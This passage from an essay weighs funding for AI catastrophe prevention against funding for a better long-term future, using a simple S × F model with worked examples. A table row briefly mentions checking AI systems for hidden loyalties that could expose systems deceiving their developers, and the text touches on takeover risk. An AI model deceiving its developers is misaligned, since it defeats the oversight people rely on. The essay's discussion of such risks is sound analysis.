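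That is 0.45 if p is 90 percent and 0.05 if p is 10 percent. If the bad future were twice as bad, survival would have a positive expected value only when p was above 50 percent.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* gives reasons to expect a low p. Indifferent or malicious people or AI systems are likely to control the worst futures, and they are the least likely to stop. For this reason, Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that preventing extinction creates little option value, although they support preventing it on other grounds. Gloor similarly argues that leaving moral questions to our descendants would protect against suffering "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed", when careful altruists are already in charge.

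Reflection may not help if people start with bad values. One commenter on the article imagined paperclip-making AIs that hold a Long Reflection to decide whether the paperclips should be green or blue. Gloor accepts that some option value remains, because our descendants will know more than we do and might find ways we have missed to reduce suffering.

Another commenter noted that these objections apply to preventing extinction, which is only one way to keep options open. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argued that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should preserve, and ideally improve, their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. In the example, improving that ability means raising p. Because p matters only if people survive, the chance of survival multiplies it, just as S multiplies F. Work that makes survivors more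 likely to choose well therefore competes with survival work for the same money.

### A good place to choose from

MacAskill proposes aiming for a society that would probably choose well. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". People can recognise such a state without knowing what the best future is, just as a teenager with no career in mind can see that a good education would help.

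MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but later generations have usually found their designs appalling. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one by one. MacAskill thinks this gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, such as when people must decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom.

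Some features of viatopia concern survival, such as very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. Others concern what people do with their safety. Many different futures would remain possible, and people would have the means and motivation to examine their values and would tend to accept better arguments. The Long Reflection is one version of viatopia, but MacAskill allows for others.

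The list is provisional, and two items on it conflict. MacAskill wants to keep many futures open, but also wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements that keep them open. Those arrangements would be a kind of lock-in. People would have to agree on procedures that are fair to very different values, which may be nearly as hard as agreeing on the values.

Aiming for viatopia makes it more practical to work towards the best outcome during a race, because a funder can protect later choices without knowing which choice is best. *Beyond Existential Risk* distinguishes two ways to do this. People can delay lock-in, or they can improve it, for example by spreading power more widely within the institutions that will govern AGI.

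### The next unit of effort

Suppose one more unit of effort, such as a year of a research team's time, could raise S by ΔS or F by ΔF. Because V = S × F, survival work would add F × ΔS to V, and flourishing work would add S × ΔF. Survival work is better when F × ΔS is larger than S × ΔF. Dividing both by S × F gives the rule

ΔS/S > ΔF/F.

The next unit of effort should go to survival if it would raise S by a larger proportion than it would raise F.

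Suppose S is 0.8, F is 0.1, and a unit of effort could add either 0.01 to S or 0.002 to F. Survival work would raise S × F by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and flourishing work would raise it by 0.8 × 0.002 = 0.0016. Flourishing work is better in this case because it would raise F by 2 percent, whereas survival work would raise S by 1.25 percent.

In a harder race, S might be 0.5, and the same effort might add only 0.0005 to F because it has less time to take effect. Survival work would still gain 0.001, but flourishing work would gain only 0.00025. If only S had changed, the effort could still add 0.002 to F and the two kinds of work would tie at 0.001, so survival work pulls ahead because flourishing work has become less effective.

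The rule applies only to the next unit, and the best opportunities are usually taken first. Suppose the foundation divides its ten million dollars into four equal grants. Successive survival grants would add 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.0025 to S, and successive flourishing grants would add a tenth as much to F. At the starting figures, two grants of each kind would add about 0.0055 to V, compared with 0.0038 for four survival grants and 0.0030 for four flourishing grants. The mixture adds more because the second grant of either kind adds less to V than the first grant of the other.

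Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) also recommends a mixture. It estimates that the problem of poor futures is about 100 times as large as that of catastrophe and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but 10 to 100 times as hard to make progress on. Together, these figures would make work on flourishing 10 to 1,000 times as valuable at the margin as work on preventing catastrophe. Forethought still treats the two as roughly comparable, which is sensible because, by its own account, its estimate of difficulty is the least certain of the three.

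### Adding outcomes worse than extinction

F already includes futures worse than extinction as negative numbers, but separating one out shows how much it matters. Suppose such a future has a probability of 0.001 and is ten times as bad as the best future is good. It then lowers V by 0.01. If a unit of effort cut its probability by a tenth and the world ended up with a future worth about zero instead, the gain would be

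0.0001 × 10 = 0.001.

This equals the gain from adding 0.01 to S, although the change in probability is a hundredth as large. To match the 0.0016 gain from flourishing work in the starting case, the effort would have to cut the probability by 16 percent. In the harder race, a 2.5 percent cut would match flourishing work, but matching survival work would still require a 10 percent cut.

These results depend heavily on numbers that nobody can check. If the probability were 0.0001, the same proportional cut would gain only 0.0001, and no historical record could show which figure is right. Giving suffering ten times as much weight would restore the original gain of 0.001, even with the lower probability.

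### How the race changes the answer

The next table applies the rule to five situations, with F at 0.1 in each. The inputs are illustrative.

| Situation | S | Added to S | Added to F | Survival gain | Flourishing gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0010 | 0.0016 |
| Hard race with little time | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.00025 |
| Last weeks before deployment | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.00025 |
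| One careful developer far ahead | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.0005 | 0.0027 |
| Five equal rivals, with the work done inside one | 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.00024 |

Having less time before AGI usually favours survival work, because new fields take years to produce results. Forethought thinks flourishing work looks better if AGI is at least three years away. If the flourishing project in the starting case achieves nothing unless the race lasts at least three years, it is better than survival work only when the chance of that is above 62.5 percent. But survival work can also come too late. In the last weeks before deployment, a developer can't invent a new method of control, though it might still improve a model's instructions on moral questions.

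A developer that is far ahead has time to be careful, so extra work on avoiding catastrophe may add less. Its values and plans for sharing power matter more, because it will probably make the permanent decisions. But if the leader is careless, work inside that company on avoiding catastrophe becomes much more valuable.

**Number of rivals.** If only the winner's system matters, work inside one of five equally matched companies has a one-in-five chance of affecting the outcome. This reduces the expected gains from survival and flourishing work by the same proportion, so the number of rivals hardly changes the choice between them. Having more rivals does strengthen the case for work that every company can use, such as published safety methods or common rules.

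**Chance of agreement.** Suppose an agreement to slow the race would raise S from 0.8 to 0.85 and F from 0.1 to 0.12. This would add 0.022 to V, so each percentage point increase in the chance of agreement adds 0.00022. In the starting case, a unit of effort spent on diplomacy would add more to V than the survival project if it raised that chance by at least 5 percentage points, and more than the flourishing project if it raised it by at least 8. When talks are hopeless, even skilled diplomats may be unable to raise the chance by one point.

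A foundation could also save its money. After the danger has passed, people will know more and have more capable AI to help them, so suppose the same effort would then add 0.01 to F. If q is the chance that the important decisions are still open at that point, saving is worth

0.8 × 0.01 × q = 0.008q.

Saving is better than working on flourishing now if q is above 20 percent, and better than working on survival now if q is above 12.5 percent. This puts Ord's argument for order into numbers. It assumes that there is no early lock-in and that later donors won't already have paid for the best projects. Forethought argues that some early work, unlike saving, builds a field of experts who will be ready when the large decisions come.

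### Work that serves both aims and work that trades them off

Some projects raise S and F together, while others raise one at the other's expense.

| Work | Relation between the aims | Effect on survival | Effect on the quality of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agreement that slows every serious competitor | Serves both | More time for safety research | More time to think before permanent decisions |
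| AI that helps people reason and decide | Serves both | Leaders may recognise dangers sooner | People may examine their values more carefully |
| Checking AI systems for secret loyalties | Serves both | May also expose systems that deceive their developers | Makes it harder for a small group to seize power |
| Good values for AI, as well as reliable control | Usually serves both | May limit the harm if people lose control | Better guidance if people keep control |
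| AI that obeys its operator in everything | Trades them off | Makes a system easier to stop | Makes it easier for the operator to become a dictator |
| A strong world government or permanent surveillance | Trades them off | Can stop terrorists and reckless developers | May lock in authoritarian rule |
| Helping one developer get far ahead | Trades them off | May give it time to be careful | Puts great power in few hands |
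| Strict confinement of AI systems, with no rights | Trades them off | Helps people stay in control | Could harm vast numbers of digital minds if they can suffer |

Work that serves both aims can do less good than specialised work. A project that added 0.006 to S and 0.001 to F would gain about 0.0014 at the starting figures, slightly less than the specialised flourishing project. But the combined project would still do some good if the foundation had misjudged either S or F.

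When work advances one aim at the expense of the other, the rule compares the proportional gain in one with the proportional loss in the other. Permanent surveillance that raised S from 0.8 to 0.84 and lowered F from 0.1 to 0.09 would fail, because a 5 percent gain is smaller than a 10 percent loss. As with a strong world government, it could pass if the danger were greater, and an expiry date would avoid most of the loss in F.

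One proposal could count as work toward either aim. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than a single actor building it alone. A coalition would reduce racing among its members and prevent any one of them from ruling alone. But it might also make China race harder, which could lower S, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, by more than the coalition raised it.

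### How much the numbers can settle

The rule follows from V = S × F, but its inputs are guesses. In the starting case, work on flourishing is the better choice only if the unit of effort adds more than 0.00125 to F. Nobody can measure F well enough to distinguish that from the assumed 0.002. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding which beliefs would change a decision than for making the decision.

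S and F also affect each other. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 0.19 and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 0.01 and a 38 percent risk. On average, F is 0.1 and S is 0.8, close to the starting figures. But if survival work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance that the world was badly run, so the expected value of the future it saves is only 0.019. Adding 0.01 to S would then gain 0.00019 instead of 0.001. If the same discount applied in the harder race, flourishing work would be slightly ahead there too.

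Forethought acknowledges an argument in the other direction. If AI turns out to need much less computing power than people now expect, takeover becomes more likely, but each unit of computing could also produce more value, so the worlds that most need saving might be worth more than average. Forethought finds this less convincing but calls the matter debatable. In a race, danger may come from hard technical problems as much as from bad government, so the discount in the example could be too large.

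Moral disagreement may matter more than any of these uncertainties. Someone who thinks a common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future might put F at 0.6. Adding 0.01 to S would then gain 0.006, nearly four times as much as adding 0.002 to F. People who disagree about values may also distrust each other's work on F. In Tremlett's symposium, the grantmaker and philosopher Tyler John described efforts to change the long-term future as long-term power grabs by people with particular values, though John called this view cynical and oversimplified. Protecting other people's ability to choose is less open to that charge than promoting one's own idea of the best future.

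If a foundation's staff are evenly split between F = 0.1 and F = 0.6, the average of the two survival gains is 0.0035, which would put survival ahead of flourishing. But taking that average requires a common unit of value for rival moral views, which philosophers don't have.
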